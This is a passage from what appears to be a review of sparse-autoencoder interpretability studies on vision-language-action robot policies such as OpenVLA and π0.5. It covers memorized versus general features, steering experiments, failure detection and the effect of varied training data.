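Within DROID, features fired in a smaller share of episodes as fine-tuning continued. Knowledge insulation, a technique that protects the pretrained backbone during fine-tuning, seemed to reverse this. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 90,000 and 0.206 with knowledge insulation. These differences are small, and Swann and colleagues say the result needs a more rigorous test.

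Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorized features depends on how Swann and colleagues built their autoencoders. A VLA splits each camera frame into hundreds of tokens, and Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens and encoded the result. Ahmed and colleagues encoded every token separately. They chose each feature's name from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped", and kept the name only if it held on new episodes. In OpenVLA, some names held even on a task the researchers had not used in any earlier step. An autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the network yielded no names.

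This shows that reliable features exist, but it doesn't contradict the percentages, because an autoencoder can have accurate features for many concepts even if most of its features respond only to particular scenes.

### Steering a robot

To steer a policy, Swann and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations at every step. Steering a feature that normally fired just before a grasp made the robot hover above the object without picking it up. Steering one that normally fired while the robot carried an object made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Each effect appeared in all three tasks they tried. But steering many other features with clear descriptions had little effect or unpredictable effects.

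Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value in OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the feature for positive x movement high reduced the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while holding random features high gave 0.48. A feature that reliably predicts a movement can therefore make that movement less frequent when it is held high.

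They also used the named features to detect failures. In simulated tasks with π0.5, their monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, while a monitor that used all the activations caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. On a real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts after about two seconds. Written explanations based on the features were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

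Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that steering one feature can't show whether it represents an object or the place where that object usually stood in training. The "carrying" feature has this ambiguity, just as the coin and the wall did, because a robot that goes to the basket also goes to the basket's usual position.

They tried to resolve it by recording a policy's activations during one task and inserting them while the robot faced another. With π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and they conclude that the activations encode fixed positions. But they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces movements. This almost replaces the output itself, so the arm would probably follow the recorded path whatever the earlier layers represent. Behavioral tests are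 better evidence that these policies depend on position. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which slightly moving objects reduced OpenVLA's success on LIBERO to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%.

### Different results on the same tasks

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) selects features by behavior. It finds turning points in the path of the robot's hand, groups similar ones into events and ranks features by how sharply their activation changes at those events. In OpenVLA, suppressing individual high-ranking features measurably reduced success. In π0.5, editing single features in the backbone had almost no effect, while suppressing features in the action expert made the policy fail under nearly every activation-based ranking.

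Jin and colleagues also replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. In OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate on LIBERO fell from 68% to zero. In π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tested. They attribute the difference to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, while π0.5 outputs continuous movements.

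The share of live features varied just as much, from 3% in OpenVLA's layer 16 to nearly 100% throughout π0.5's backbone. Part of this difference may arise because OpenVLA's autoencoders had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons, but the share also ranged from 15% to 97% within π0.5's action expert, where the autoencoders were all the same size. DuPlessie's 80% dead-feature rate therefore can't be attributed to Ms. Pac-Man without comparable results from other games and layers.

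The training objective matters too. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot policies using measures from Swann and colleagues. Features that anticipate future states were clearest in a policy that generates images of the future before it acts.

Continuous quantities may cause a difficulty that does come from the environment. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a quantity such as a robot's hand position can trace a curve through activation space. An ordinary autoencoder covers the curve with many features, each active on a short stretch. Such a feature may fire in only a few episodes and look like memorization, although it is part of a general representation of position.

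The paper instead gives each feature several numbers, so that one feature can represent the whole curve. In one test, editing features for the camera image redirected the robot's reach to another object. The new method reproduced 85% of the intended effect with about 20 features, while an ordinary autoencoder reproduced 97% with about 36.

### Varied demonstrations and varied levels

The rise in general features from LIBERO to DROID resembles the CoinRun result behind the diversity hypothesis, but the two studies measured different things. Swann and colleagues count a feature as interpretable even if it fires only in one recognizable kitchen, while the CoinRun raters marked features down for responding to background scenery. In the hand-checked sample, 34 of 40 π0.5 features were interpretable with LIBERO and 31 of 40 with DROID. General features were more common with the more varied data,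 but interpretable features were not, although samples this small could miss a moderate difference.

LIBERO's demonstrations also can't be counted like levels, because its 1,693 episodes take place in only about 20 visual environments. A hundred recordings at the same table vary the arm's path, but they don't separate an object from its usual position. LIBERO is closer in size to the smallest CoinRun training sets when measured by layouts rather than episodes.

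Imitation may also make memorization easier, because a policy that copies demonstrations only has to match the recorded actions in the states the demonstrators visited. A CoinRun agent learns from its own play, including the situations that follow its mistakes, so even a single level gives it some variety.

The models also differ in that the CoinRun agents learned their features from scratch, while π0.5 had already trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data before fine-tuning. Its features seemed to become less general during fine-tuning, so narrow demonstrations may erode general features that already exist. In CoinRun, training on a small number of levels would prevent such features from forming.

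The robot studies therefore support the claim that narrow training favors features tied to particular situations, but they provide little evidence that variety makes features easier to interpret. Researchers could isolate the effect of variety by fine-tuning π0.5 on equal numbers of DROID episodes from either a few scenes or many, then sorting the features with the same classifier. To test variety in game levels, they could fit autoencoders to the CoinRun agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels and measure the share of new levels in which each feature fires. Rating the same features for interpretability would show whether interpretability rises with that share.
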